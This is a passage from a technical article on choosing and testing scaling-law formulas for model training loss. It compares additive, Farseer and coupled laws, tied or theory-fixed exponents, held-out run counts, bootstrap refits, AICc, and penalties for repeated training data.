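Later tests on their main grid of about 400 runs gave conflicting results. The table gives errors in percent. Videau and colleagues report average absolute errors, and Bryant and Liu report root-mean-square errors in the logarithm of the loss, which are close to percentage errors when small.

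| Study | Held-out runs | Additive law | Farseer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videau and colleagues | Inside the grid | 0.77 | 1.73 |
| | Larger N | 1.48 | 2.37 |
| | Larger D | 1.98 | 4.13 |
| | Far beyond in both | 2.46 | 2.43 |
| | Highest compute at each fixed ratio | 2.34 | 0.80 |
| Bryant and Liu | Random fifths of the grid | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| | Highest compute | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| | Largest D | 1.5 | 0.7 |

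The additive law's error inside the grid is similar in both studies, while the Farseer law's differs almost sixfold. Differences in the runs or the error measure therefore cannot explain much of the Farseer gap. The average absolute error can't exceed the root-mean-square error on the same runs, so using different measures would make that gap smaller.

On SK-Grid, the Farseer law's error inside the grid was 1.66% when Videau and colleagues fitted it to the full grid, but 0.82% when they fitted it to the much smaller L-shaped grid. On the Farseer code runs, the corresponding errors were 0.89% and 0.53%. Extra runs from the interior should help to predict the interior, so the most likely explanation is that the optimiser missed better solutions on the full grids.

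Videau and colleagues suspected a fitting problem, so they also tried the original Farseer procedure, which starts with the differences in loss between neighbouring token budgets at each model size. It gave no clear improvement in most tests, but for larger D it matched the coupled law, whose error on the Farseer runs was 0.88%, compared with 4.13% from the direct fit.

The number of starting points does not explain the difference. Videau and colleagues used 2,000 restarts and Bryant and Liu used 200, while Li, Li and colleagues used only 64 and still reached an R² of about 0.92 on seven distant runs. The studies also drew their starting points from different ranges and set different limits on the parameters, and either could matter for a law with exponentials inside exponentials.

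The studies also summarise their refits differently. Bryant and Liu report the median of 200 refits for the two extrapolation tests, while Videau and colleagues report the mean of five. One bad refit can raise a mean of five considerably but hardly moves a median of 200. Even in Bryant and Liu's test on the largest token budget, where the Farseer law's typical refit was much better than the additive law's, its worst refits were not. Its 95% interval ran from 0.6% to 2.1%, compared with 1.4% to 1.8% for the additive law.

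The seven distant runs, which use 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the grid, were the original test of extrapolation. Bryant and Liu found that the Farseer law predicted them closely, clearly better than the additive law and about as well as their own eight-parameter law. Videau and colleagues found no advantage over the additive law, but the Farseer law's error averaged 2.43% with a standard deviation of 1.93 percentage points, so some of their refits must have predicted these runs much better than others.

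For a grid of 400 runs, this evidence points to difficulty in fitting the Farseer law more than to overfitting. But Li, Zheng and colleagues chose the formula by studying these runs, so its success there is weaker evidence about its accuracy on other grids. On the highest-compute Chinchilla runs, Bryant and Liu measured an error of 1.5% for the Farseer law and 2.3% for the additive law. On a grid of only 35 runs, both laws had a median error of 3.7%, but the upper end of the interval was 11.4% for the Farseer law and 6.0% for the additive law. That test held out just four runs, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the variance formula's prediction.

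Someone with a few dozen runs therefore has little reason to start with the Farseer law. Its original fitting procedure also needs several evenly spaced token budgets at each model size, which a small or L-shaped grid may not have.

### Tied exponents

Setting two exponents equal removes a parameter without requiring anyone to know either exponent's value. It assumes that two effects change at the same rate, and a grid of training runs may not be enough to test that assumption.

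Bryant and Liu tried this with the term c · N^γ/D^δ in their eight-parameter law, where D is the number of unique tokens or training examples. Setting δ equal to γ gives c · (N/D)^γ. The table shows the root-mean-square error, in log loss, on the runs with the most compute.

| Runs | Separate exponents | Tied exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 35-run language grid | 0.014 | 0.014 |
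| Language models, mostly on repeated text | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.083 | 0.290 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.127 | 1.136 |

The tie did little or no harm on the language grids, and on the 35-run grid it lowered the upper end of the 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.063. Bryant and Liu suggest that the shared exponent stabilises the fit when total and unique data rise together. In the image experiments, they varied total and unique data independently over a wide range, and the tie caused large errors.

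A tie that looks harmless on a narrow grid can therefore fail on a target outside it. For example, if all the runs train on fresh text, they give little evidence about whether the tie will hold when a larger model repeats its text many times.

### Exponents fixed by theory

Fixing an exponent at a theoretical value saves more variance than tying it, but the forecast then depends on the theory. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of language models determine the exponents, while the text and the details of the architecture mainly change the coefficients. Their law has four parameters:

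L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Here m is the network's width (the length of the vectors it uses to represent tokens) and ℓ is its number of layers. The exponent of 1/3 comes from an analysis of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and of how the loss gradients shrink as those probabilities become concentrated on a few tokens. The width term describes interference between concepts when a network represents more of them than its vectors have dimensions. The depth term assumes that layers do similar work and average out one another's errors.

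A model with width m and depth ℓ has roughly N = 12m²ℓ parameters. Choosing the best width and depth for each N turns the last two terms of the law into c_N/N^(1/3), which leaves only three parameters to fit. Some grids of training runs cannot determine more than these three. In the Farseer models, for example, width is proportional to depth, so the runs cannot separate c_m from c_ℓ.

Liu and Gore compared the fixed exponents with free ones on 235 of the 245 reconstructed Chinchilla runs and 324 of the 404 Farseer runs.

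| Runs | Exponent | Theory | Free estimate | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 2.2 |
| | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 0.2 |
| | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.7 |
| Farseer | Model size | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 3.3 |
| | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 1.7 |

They call the free estimates broadly consistent with the theory. For prediction, the cut-off of 1.4 standard errors is stricter. Applied to one exponent at a time, it would fix the depth and data exponents on the Chinchilla runs but free the width exponent and both Farseer exponents. The difference matters when extrapolating to much larger models. Suppose two size terms both equal 0.33 for a billion-parameter model. At 100 billion parameters, the term with an exponent of 1/3 falls to 0.071 and the term with an exponent of 0.30 falls to 0.083.

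The choice of runs also makes the agreement less convincing. Liu and Gore dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the fewest tokens and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest losses, because the theory applies only to well-trained models. They chose how many runs to drop by minimising the average standard error of the fitted coefficients, which tends to make the reported errors too small. They did not compare the fixed and free versions on held-out runs.

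The theory also doesn't settle whether the law should be additive. Liu and Gore treat interactions as small corrections, whereas Videau and colleagues found an interaction throughout the Farseer grid. Their additive fit to that grid gave a data exponent of 0.24, well below the 0.349 from the trimmed runs. The two teams used different loss scales and fitting procedures, so the omitted runs may not explain the whole difference. But a data exponent that changes this much is a poor candidate for a universal constant unless the theory specifies which runs to include.

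Fixed exponents also make the remaining parameters look more certain than they are. For the Chinchilla runs, the four-parameter law gives a loss floor of 1.785 ± 0.006 and the three-parameter law gives 1.762 ± 0.003, a gap several times either standard error. The four-parameter law implies a best ratio of 36 tokens per parameter, while the three-parameter law implies 24. The three-parameter law assumes that every model has the best shape, so it treats any loss from a poor shape as an effect of model size.

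Still, when runs are few, fixing the exponents at their theoretical values may be the best option. Liu and Gore used six models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, to estimate the width coefficient, the depth coefficient and the floor. Fitting the two exponents as well would have meant estimating five parameters from six models. Refitting the law with slightly different fixed exponents then shows how much the forecast depends on the theory.

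### Borrowed parameters

Parameter values can come from earlier fits when no theory supplies them, but they do not always transfer. The A and α that Choshen and colleagues borrowed worked well for OLMo but badly for OPT.

Borrowing coefficients from another model family is riskier than borrowing exponents. Liu and Gore used the same exponents for every family, but their data coefficient was 2,178 for Pythia, 1,084 for Chinchilla and 918 for Farseer. At 100 billion tokens, these give data terms of 0.47, 0.23 and 0.20, so using Pythia's coefficient for Chinchilla would add 0.24 to the predicted loss. Liu and Gore suggest that Pythia's large, constant batch size partly explains its high coefficient. Differences in tokenisers and test text can also change the coefficients.

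Borrowing only the exponents is usually safer, because the new runs can still determine E, A and B. But exponents vary too, especially in the coupled law. With unlimited data, the reducible loss in that law falls as N^(−αk). Videau and colleagues' fits give αk = 0.13 on the Farseer grid and 0.23 on SK-Grid. A hundredfold increase in N would leave 55% of the reducible loss on the first and 35% on the second. The exponents α, β and k also depend on one another, so borrowing one while refitting the others can combine incompatible values.

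A less rigid approach treats the borrowed value as additional evidence. Suppose that twelve new runs give α = 0.42 with a standard error of 0.08, and that estimates from comparable families centre on 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Weighting each value by the inverse of its variance gives 0.356, with a standard error of 0.036. More runs would give the new estimate more weight, whereas a fixed value would stay at 0.34. The standard deviation of 0.04 should describe differences between families, not the much smaller error of a single published fit.

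### Regressions without a fixed formula

Some regressions that assume almost nothing about the shape of the loss surface can still predict well inside a grid. On the 245 reconstructed Chinchilla runs, kernel and neural-network regressions can have nearly half the validation error of the additive law. This is evidence against the idea that simple laws predict best, and it suggests that much of the additive law's error on those runs is systematic.

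But it does not show that such regressions can forecast a larger run. If the validation runs are a random sample of the grid, most have fitted runs on every side. A kernel regression predicts each loss mainly from nearby runs. With a Gaussian kernel, a run three length-scales away has only about 1% of the influence of a run at the same point. Far outside the grid, the prediction returns to a preset baseline, often the average of the fitted losses. The regression may therefore predict that a model much larger than any in the grid will have a higher loss than the largest fitted model.

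A neural network made of piecewise-linear units fails differently, because it extrapolates linearly far enough from the data. If its inputs and output are logarithms, that line is a power law without a floor, and the outermost runs largely determine its slope.

Videau and colleagues used flexible regressions within the Farseer grid, where such methods work best. They estimated the best ratio of tokens to parameters there with a local polynomial fit and a Gaussian process (a kernel regression that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions), which let them avoid choosing a formula for the loss. Extending the ratio beyond the grid did require a formula, so they fitted power laws to their estimates.

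Tests inside and outside a grid can also rank the same laws differently, as the Chinchilla results for Bryant and Liu's eight-parameter law show. A flexible regression is therefore more useful as a check on a formula than as a replacement for it. If the regression predicts random held-out runs much better than the scaling law, the law is probably missing a pattern in the runs. With only a dozen runs, each point has too few neighbours for this check to be reliable.

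## How many held-out points the choice needs

When there are few held-out runs, one or two of them can determine which law has the lower average error, so the law that ranks first may not be the better one. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap between the two laws' errors and on how much that gap varies from run to run.

### A paired comparison

Both laws predict the same held-out runs, so the best test compares them run by run. The difference at each run is the simplified law's absolute percentage error minus the full law's. The average difference is the full law's advantage, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of held-out runs.

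Suppose that the advantage averages 0.2 percentage points and that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Held-out runs | Standard error | Advantage in standard errors | Needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The threshold in the last column is higher for small sets because the standard deviation also has to be estimated from the same few runs.

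With about 36 independent runs, the true advantage therefore equals two standard errors. If the advantage were half as large, at 0.1 points, the number of runs needed would quadruple to 144. With 36 runs, there is only about a 50% chance of passing the test, because the measured advantage falls below the true one about half the time. An 80% chance takes about 70 runs.

Pairing helps because the two laws tend to make similar errors on the same runs. For example, an unlucky seed that raises one run's loss affects both laws' errors on that run. If each law's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.72, the differences between the paired errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. Someone who compared the two averages as if they came from separate sets of runs would need 128 runs instead of 36 to reach two standard errors.

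### Runs that share an error

The calculation assumes that each run provides independent evidence, but runs of the same model size often don't. If a law predicts too high a loss for a 6-billion-parameter model at one token budget, it probably does so at the others too, so testing more budgets adds little new information.

When n runs form groups of m, and the differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the set is worth only n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. For example, 36 runs, 12 from each of three model sizes, are worth about 11 independent runs if ρ is 0.2 and about 5.5 if ρ is 0.5. As ρ approaches 1, that number falls toward three, however many token budgets the set includes.

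Several points from one training run overlap even more, because they share a random seed, the same order of training text and most of their training. Bryant and Liu collected 300 losses for small language models trained on children's stories, but from only 30 long runs. They branched each run at ten points and lowered the learning rate on each branch to get a finished model. At ρ = 0.5, the 300 losses carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. Their test on the largest dataset used at most five of the long runs.

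The table shows the sets that Videau and colleagues held out. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 within each model size and an even split of the 36 Farseer runs between sizes.

| Grid | Held-out set | Runs | Model sizes | Worth in independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Larger N | 36 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Farseer | Larger D | 66 | 22 | 33 |
| Farseer | Far beyond in both | 7 | – | 7 at most |
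| SK-Grid | Larger N | 7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| SK-Grid | Larger D | 33 | 11 | 16.5 |
| SK-Grid | Far beyond in both | 3 | – | 3 at most |

The sets for larger D contain the three longest budgets at each remaining model size. Even these numbers may be too generous, since an error in the data term could affect all the long runs at once.

A small set can still be enough if the gap is large. On the three distant SK-Grid runs, the coupled law's average error was 4.5 points below the additive law's. With three independent runs, a gap that large passes the 95% test if the differences have a standard deviation below 1.8 points. On the seven distant Farseer runs, the gap was only 0.15 points. If the differences there had a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error would be 0.23, which is larger than the gap, so the two laws could not be ranked from those runs.

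The error bars that Videau and colleagues give for these averages are standard deviations over five refits, all tested on the same distant runs. They don't measure how much the averages would change with a different set of distant runs, so they don't settle the question.

The test at fixed ratios of tokens to parameters used more held-out runs, 112 in 14 groups of eight. The published spread for this test describes variation between groups, so it gives a rough standard error. The coupled law beat the additive law by 1.74 points, which is nearly six standard errors even without pairing. It beat the nine-parameter Farseer law by 0.20 points, or 1.6 standard errors. The 112 runs clearly favour the coupled law over the additive one, but its lead over the Farseer law is in doubt. A paired comparison of the 14 groups might show whether that lead is real.

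### Why R² misleads on small sets

R² compares a law's squared error with the variance of the held-out losses:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the held-out losses)

The same prediction error can therefore give very different R² scores. Suppose a law's typical error is 0.02. R² is 0.996 if the held-out losses have a standard deviation of 0.30, 0.56 if the standard deviation is 0.03, and −0.78 if it is 0.015. A handful of large runs usually have similar losses, so they tend to produce low or negative scores even when the predictions are good. With a single run, the variance is zero and R² is undefined.

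For this reason, Videau and colleagues report R² only inside the grid and use percentage errors for the runs beyond it. Within one held-out set, R² ranks laws in the same order as squared error, but averaging R² over several sets gives extra weight to the sets whose losses vary least. At 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the coupled law had a higher average R² than the separate power laws (0.97 against 0.96), even though its average percentage error was also higher.

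### What a small grid loses

Each held-out run leaves one fewer for the fit. Suppose a grid has 12 runs, with four model sizes, each double the last, and three token budgets. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that loss is linear in log N and that the target model is four times larger than the largest in the grid.

With all 12 runs, the forecast has a standard error of 0.95σ from noise in the losses, where σ is the noise in one run. Removing three runs at random raises it to about 1.1σ. Removing the three runs of the largest model raises it to 1.67σ, because the remaining runs cover a narrower range and lie farther from the target.

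Holding out the largest runs also favours the simplified law. In this example, it increases the standard error of the slope by 58%. Suppose the slope is the extra parameter and its true value is 1.3 standard errors from the fixed value when the fit uses all 12 runs. By the one-parameter rule, the slope is worth estimating. When the fit uses only the nine remaining runs, the same distance is 0.8 standard errors, so the test tends to favour the law that fixes the slope. The researcher would then choose the wrong law for the actual forecast, which can use all 12 runs.

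The final forecast should come from refitting the chosen law to every run, including those held out for the comparison. Refitting recovers the precision lost by holding out runs, but it doesn't remove the bias in the choice of law.

### Ways of splitting the runs

Cross-validation reduces the loss of fitting data by holding out different runs in turn, so each run is used to fit the formula in some rounds and to test it in others. The table compares three ways of splitting the same 12 runs.

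| Scheme | Number of fits | Runs in each fit | Held-out points | Groups held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one run out | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Leave one size out | 4 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Leave the largest size out | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Leaving out one run at a time keeps as much data as possible in each fit. But like any random split, it mostly tests how well a law interpolates within the grid, because each fit still includes two other runs with the same model size and three with the same token budget as the held-out run.

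Leaving out one size at a time tests the law on a model size it was not fitted to. Two of the four fits only interpolate, because they leave out a middle size. The fit without the smallest models extrapolates downwards, and only the fit without the largest models extrapolates upwards, as the forecast will. The four sets of errors are also not fully independent, because any two fits share half of the 12 runs.

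Leaving out the largest runs comes closest to the real task but provides the fewest points. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, used this scheme for models that receive further training on long documents after their ordinary training. They predicted the logarithm of perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on tokens that depend on distant context. A seven-parameter additive law fitted to 75 runs at three model sizes predicted 25 runs at a fourth. The same formula fitted to 100 runs at four sizes predicted nine runs at a fifth, more than three times larger. The average error was below 2% in both tests. Because the 34 held-out runs cover only two model sizes, they are better evidence of how well the law predicts across token budgets than across model sizes.

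Moving the cut between fitted and held-out runs can give more extrapolation tests from one grid. Bryant and Liu sort the runs by compute or by amount of data, fit the law to the lowest 40%, and record its errors on the rest. They repeat this with the cut raised five percentage points at a time, up to 85%, and use the errors to put a 90% interval around a new prediction. The interval needs at least 19 recorded errors because it leaves out 5% at each end. It also assumes that errors beyond the grid will resemble those within it.

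Forty percent of 12 runs is fewer than five, too few to determine a five-parameter law. The first cut would have to come later, leaving only a few runs above it. The same runs also appear above several cuts, so ten cuts do not provide ten independent tests.

For a small grid, leaving out one size at a time is usually the best way to compare laws, as long as the runs left each time can still determine the laws' parameters. The prediction for the largest size is worth checking separately, because an average over all sizes can hide a large error there.

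### A choice made with ten groups

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* even though they had 1,800 training runs. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks (experts) and use only a few for each token. Their laws predict the best learning rate and batch size, not the loss, from a measure of scale, X, and the activation ratio, A, which is the share of experts in use. X is training compute for the learning rate and the number of training tokens for the batch size.

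The 1,800 runs gave far fewer points for the fit, because it took a whole grid of runs to find the best settings for one model and token budget. These points covered six model sizes and four activation ratios. Tian and colleagues held out one size at a time, then one ratio at a time. They averaged the median errors of the held-out groups, so a group with many points could not dominate the result.

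The errors in the table are base-2 logarithms of the ratio between predicted and observed settings. An error of 0.15 means the prediction was off by a factor of 1.11, and 0.35 means a factor of 1.27.

| Formula | Parameters of the law | Learning rate, size left out | Learning rate, ratio left out | Batch size, size left out | Batch size, ratio left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c · X^γ | 2 | 0.316 | 0.355 | 0.295 | 0.271 |
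| c · X^γ · A^δ | 3 | 0.176 | 0.153 | 0.282 | 0.221 |
| c · X^(γ + ε·log₂A) · A^δ | 4 | 0.205 | 0.150 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| c₁ · X^γ + c₂ · A^δ | 4 | 0.216 | 0.201 | 0.312 | 0.276 |

The simplified three-parameter law is a special case of the four-parameter law on the third row, which lets the effect of scale change with the activation ratio. The simplified law had the lower error in three of the four tests, and its error was only 0.003 higher in the other. Tian and colleagues chose it because it predicted about as well with one fewer parameter.

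Their intervals for the different formulas overlap, and they state that they have too few groups to establish a significant advantage for the simplified law or to rule out an effect of scale that changes with A. The evidence for including A at all is stronger, at least for the learning rate, where including A roughly halved the error. The gain for the batch size was small.

Tian and colleagues also held out one much larger model, with 12 billion total parameters and an activation ratio of 1/64, lower than any in the fit. They fixed their predictions before looking at its losses. The settings from their law gave a training loss 0.10% and 0.14% lower than the settings from two older laws refitted to the same data. These gaps barely exceed the 0.1% margin within which they treat settings as near-optimal, and they come from one target without repeated seeds. The older laws don't include A, so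 the test gives evidence about whether to include it, but not about whether its effect should interact with scale.

### What bootstrap refits measure

Refitting two laws hundreds of times does not create hundreds of new tests, because the held-out runs stay the same. Bryant and Liu drew 200 bootstrap samples from the fitted runs, refitted both laws to each sample, and recorded each law's win rate, the share of refits in which it had the lower error on the held-out runs. They then used a sign test, which counts each refit as a new test and gives the probability of a result at least this uneven if each law were equally likely to win each refit.

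The win rate shows how much the ranking depends on which runs were fitted. If one law wins 98% of the refits, fitting a slightly different set of runs would probably not change the result. But all 200 refits are tested on the same held-out runs. If those runs happen to favour one law, for example because an unusual seed gave one of them a high loss, they favour it in every refit.

The p-value also depends on how many refits the researcher chooses to run. A win rate of 60% gives p = 0.20 with 50 refits, p = 0.006 with 200, and p far below one in a million with 1,000. All three cases use the same training runs, so the smaller p-values cannot represent more evidence about the two laws.

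On the grid of 35 language-model runs, Bryant and Liu's eight-parameter law beat the additive law in 86% of the refits, a highly significant result by their sign test. But a sign test that counts runs gives p = 0.125 even if one law wins on all four held-out runs. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six held-out runs, with the same law winning on all six. Bryant and Liu caution against reading anything into narrow margins on this grid.

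Each law also gets the same results on this grid whether Bryant and Liu hold out the runs with the most compute or those with the most data, so the two tests almost certainly used the same four runs. Bryant and Liu still count them as separate tests in their total of 16 wins in 18.

Bootstrap refits remain useful for spotting an unstable fit. Each repetition should also resample the held-out runs to include the uncertainty from the held-out set, drawing them in whole groups if they share a model size or a training run. This gives a reliable interval when there are enough groups. It can't help much with three held-out runs, because drawing three with replacement gives only ten distinct samples, ignoring order.

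Bryant and Liu do not use the bootstrap to put intervals around new predictions, because its spread leaves out both the noise in a new run and any error in the formula.

### AICc: a comparison without held-out runs

When no runs can be spared, an information criterion can compare laws using only their fits. AICc is the Akaike information criterion with a correction for small samples. For a least-squares fit, up to a constant that is the same for every law,

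AICc = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1).

Here n is the number of runs, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and K is the number of parameters in the law plus one for the noise variance, which is also estimated. The last two terms are the penalty for complexity. The law with the lower AICc is preferable.

| Parameters of the law | K | Penalty with 12 runs | With 24 runs | With 50 runs |
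|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 28.8 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 16.7 |
| 8 | 9 | 108.0 | 30.9 | 22.5 |

With 12 runs, an eight-parameter law has a penalty 79.2 higher than a five-parameter law. To offset this, it must lower n · ln(RSS/n) by 79.2, so ln(RSS) must fall by 79.2/12 = 6.6. The squared error must therefore shrink by a factor of e^6.6, or about 700. With 50 runs, the penalty is only 8.5 higher, and a 16% fall in squared error is enough.

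The coupled law adds only one parameter to the additive law, so it requires a much smaller drop in squared error. The error must fall by two thirds with 12 runs, by 16% with 24 and by 5% with 50.

Leaving the noise variance out of K makes a large difference when runs are few. With 12 runs, it would lower the requirement from 700-fold to 39-fold. The formula also stops working when n is K + 1 or less, so it cannot score an eight-parameter law on ten runs.

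Much of the penalty with 12 runs arises because the fit estimates the noise from the few remaining residuals. If repeated seeds provide a separate estimate of σ², the earlier rule applies instead, and each extra parameter has to lower the sum of squared residuals by more than 2σ². Three extra parameters then have to lower it by more than 6σ², regardless of the number of runs. Using some compute for repeated seeds can therefore allow a comparison that would be ruled out under AICc alone.

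AICc estimates how well a law would predict new losses at the same (N, D) pairs, not at much larger ones, and a larger sample does not change this. It also treats the residuals as independent noise, so ten checkpoints from one run would count as ten runs and make the penalty too small.

### AICc on seven points

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, used AICc to choose formulas for networks that predict how metals respond to light. They trained three kinds of network on datasets of seven sizes, from 2,500 to 160,000 materials, and averaged the loss over three seeds at each size, so each formula was fitted to seven points.

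For the effect of dataset size, they compared a plain power law with two parameters, a power law with a floor, and a "broken" power law whose slope changes at a certain dataset size. The last two have three parameters each.

| Formula | Parameters of the law | AICc, network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2 | −36.20 | −34.87 | −39.91 |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | −29.20 | −27.87 | −32.91 |
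| Broken power law | 3 | −57.74 | −44.88 | −57.70 |

Adding a floor raised AICc by 7.00 for every network. That is the extra penalty for a third parameter when there are seven points, so the floor did not reduce the squared error. The broken power law also has a third parameter, but it reduced the squared error by factors of about 59, 11 and 34.

These penalties leave the noise variance out of K. Including it would double the cost of the extra parameter from 7 to 14. The broken power law would still win for all three networks, but its lead for the second would shrink from 10 to 3. (The AIC formula printed in the paper has a wrong sign and a factor of 2 where n should be, but the published values match the usual formula.)

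For the effect of model size, Großmann and colleagues chose the power law with a floor for all three networks, although the broken power law had a slightly better AICc for one of them (−56.10 against −54.73). They attributed this to the flexibility of an additional parameter. But their table shows that the better-scoring version of the broken power law has three parameters, the same number as the law they chose, and that the version with the additional parameter did much worse. Choosing the same law for consistency was still reasonable, because the AICc gap corresponds to an 18% difference in squared error on seven points.

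They also fitted dataset size and model size together, once with an additive formula and once with a formula that raises the sum to a power, as Kaplan and colleagues did. The second formula's AICc was lower by 91 for one network and 74 for another. Both formulas have five parameters, so their AICc penalties are equal and the whole difference comes from the fit. This supports an interaction between model size and data well outside language modelling, but only within the fitted range.

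### Choosing among many formulas

A held-out set gives a fair estimate of a law's error only if it was not used to choose the law. Suppose ten laws all have a true average error of 1.5%, and chance shifts each measured error by about 0.2 points because the held-out set is small. If these shifts are independent, the law with the lowest measured error will appear to have an error of about 1.2%, but it would do no better than the others on new runs. This bias grows with the number of laws and shrinks with the number of held-out runs. It is also smaller when the laws make similar errors, as nested laws often do.

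Qiao and colleagues compared their additive law with several alternatives, including laws with no offset, a non-negative offset, the two token budgets combined, or interaction terms. They kept the one that extrapolated best overall, so its reported error of less than 2% probably slightly underestimates the error on new runs.

The law they chose also has a negative offset, although the quantity it predicts cannot be negative. They accept this and treat the formula as valid only over a finite range. A formula that predicts best on a few held-out model sizes can still have the wrong long-run behaviour.

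A later test in the same paper provides some independent support. Qiao and colleagues switched to a constant learning rate, averaged the last four checkpoints before each measurement, and found that the same formula still extrapolated well. The losses were new and the coefficients were refitted, but the test was not fully independent because the model sizes were the same.

The cleanest protection is to keep one or more runs out of both the fit and the choice of formula, and to write down predictions of their losses before looking at them, as Tian and colleagues did. A researcher with too few runs for that can limit the choice in advance to one full law and one simplified law. Comparing a simplified law with four rivals instead of one raises the usual threshold from 2 to about 2.5 standard errors, which in the opening example raises the required number of independent runs from 36 to 56.

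### With three held-out points or fewer

With three independent held-out runs, the average gap has to be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences to pass the 95% test. With two runs, it has to be nine times the standard deviation. A single run gives no estimate of the standard deviation, so the paired test isn't possible.

A few held-out runs are more useful for exposing a serious failure than for choosing between two similar laws. If a law misses a well-tuned run by many times the seed noise and the forecast's uncertainty, something is wrong with the formula, the fit or the run. If both laws miss by similar amounts, the result is not a reason to prefer either.

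The placement of the runs then matters more than their number. In the earlier example of an L-shaped grid without its far corner, the additive law predicted a reducible loss of 0.822 at that corner and the coupled law predicted 0.707. This 0.115 gap is more than 40 times the typical seed noise of 0.0027, so one run there could separate the two laws if the fits were precise. A run near the middle of the grid could not, because both laws predict almost the same loss there. Before training a test run, a researcher should therefore calculate both predictions at each (N, D) pair within the compute budget and choose a pair where they differ by much more than their uncertainty. If the result is surprising, the researcher should do a second run with another seed or learning rate.

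When the held-out runs can't settle the choice, four checks on the whole grid of fitted runs still provide evidence: the extra parameter's distance from its fixed value in standard errors, the pattern of the residuals, AICc, and the errors from leaving out one size at a time. These checks use the same data, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. If they conflict or show no clear preference, the simplified law is a sensible default for a forecast near the grid.

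For a distant forecast, it is safer to refit both laws to all the runs and compare their predictions at the target. If the difference is too small to affect the decision, either law will do. If it is larger, three held-out runs are too few to justify reporting only one law, and the next training run should be chosen to best distinguish between them.

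## Repeated data as a full case

Good text is limited, so developers often train a model on the same tokens several times. A repeated token usually improves the model less than a new one would, and after enough passes the loss on new text starts to rise. The additive law describes neither effect because it treats every token as new. Forecasting these runs requires extra parameters, and developers usually have few runs that can determine them.

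Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first, so D = U(1 + R). The loss added by repetition is the measured loss minus the loss the additive law predicts for D unique tokens.

### Three formulas for the repetition cost

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds one of three penalties to the additive law. Each penalty is a special case of the next.

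| Penalty | Formula | Fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | P · R · (N/U) | δ = κ = γ = 1 |
| Two-parameter | P · R · (N/U)^κ | δ = γ = 1 |
| Four-parameter | P · R^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ | None |

In all three forms, a larger model overfits a small text more, and every extra pass makes this worse. The forms differ in how fast the penalty grows. In the one-parameter form, doubling R or N doubles the penalty, and doubling U halves it. In the four-parameter form, with the values that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to their main grid (δ = 1.675, κ = 1.345, γ = 0.636), doubling R multiplies the penalty by 3.2, doubling N multiplies it by 2.5, and doubling U divides it by 1.8. For a model with 250 million parameters that makes eight passes over 200 million tokens, the fitted penalty is 0.135.

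### What each design identifies

Taking logarithms of the four-parameter penalty gives

log(cost) = log P + δ log R + κ log N − κγ log U.

If the additive part is already known, this is a linear equation with four unknowns: log P, δ, κ and the product κγ. Identifying them takes at least four repeated runs in which the logarithms of R, N and U do not satisfy a linear relation. Holding one of the three constant violates this condition, as does holding a ratio constant, which is the same problem the additive law has on a ray.

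| What the repeated runs share | What they determine | What stays unknown | Formula they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same R | κ, γ and P · R^δ | δ | c · (N/U^γ)^κ, for that R only |
| The same N | δ, κγ and P · N^κ | κ and γ separately | c · R^δ/U^ε, for that model size only |
| The same U | δ, κ and P/U^(κγ) | γ | c · R^δ · N^κ, for that text size only |
| The same N/U | δ, κ(1 − γ) and P · (N/U)^κ | κ and γ separately | c · R^δ · U^ε, for that ratio only |

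If every repeated run makes exactly one extra pass, R^δ equals 1 for any δ, so the runs determine P but give no information about δ.

The last row also provides a test that needs only two runs. With γ = 1, as in the one- and two-parameter forms, the repetition penalty depends on N and U only through their ratio, so two runs with the same ratio and number of passes should have the same penalty at any scale. With the fitted values above, κ(1 − γ) is 0.49, so making both the model and the text ten times larger triples the penalty.

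Keeping the total number of tokens fixed causes a less obvious problem. For example, every run might use 1.6 billion tokens, made up of 800, 400, 200 or 100 million unique tokens and 1, 3, 7 or 15 extra passes. R and U both vary, but U is inversely proportional to 1 + R, and the logarithms of R and 1 + R have a correlation of 0.996. The runs therefore determine little more than the sum δ + κγ, and the standard error of δ is about 12 times as large as it would be if R and U varied independently.

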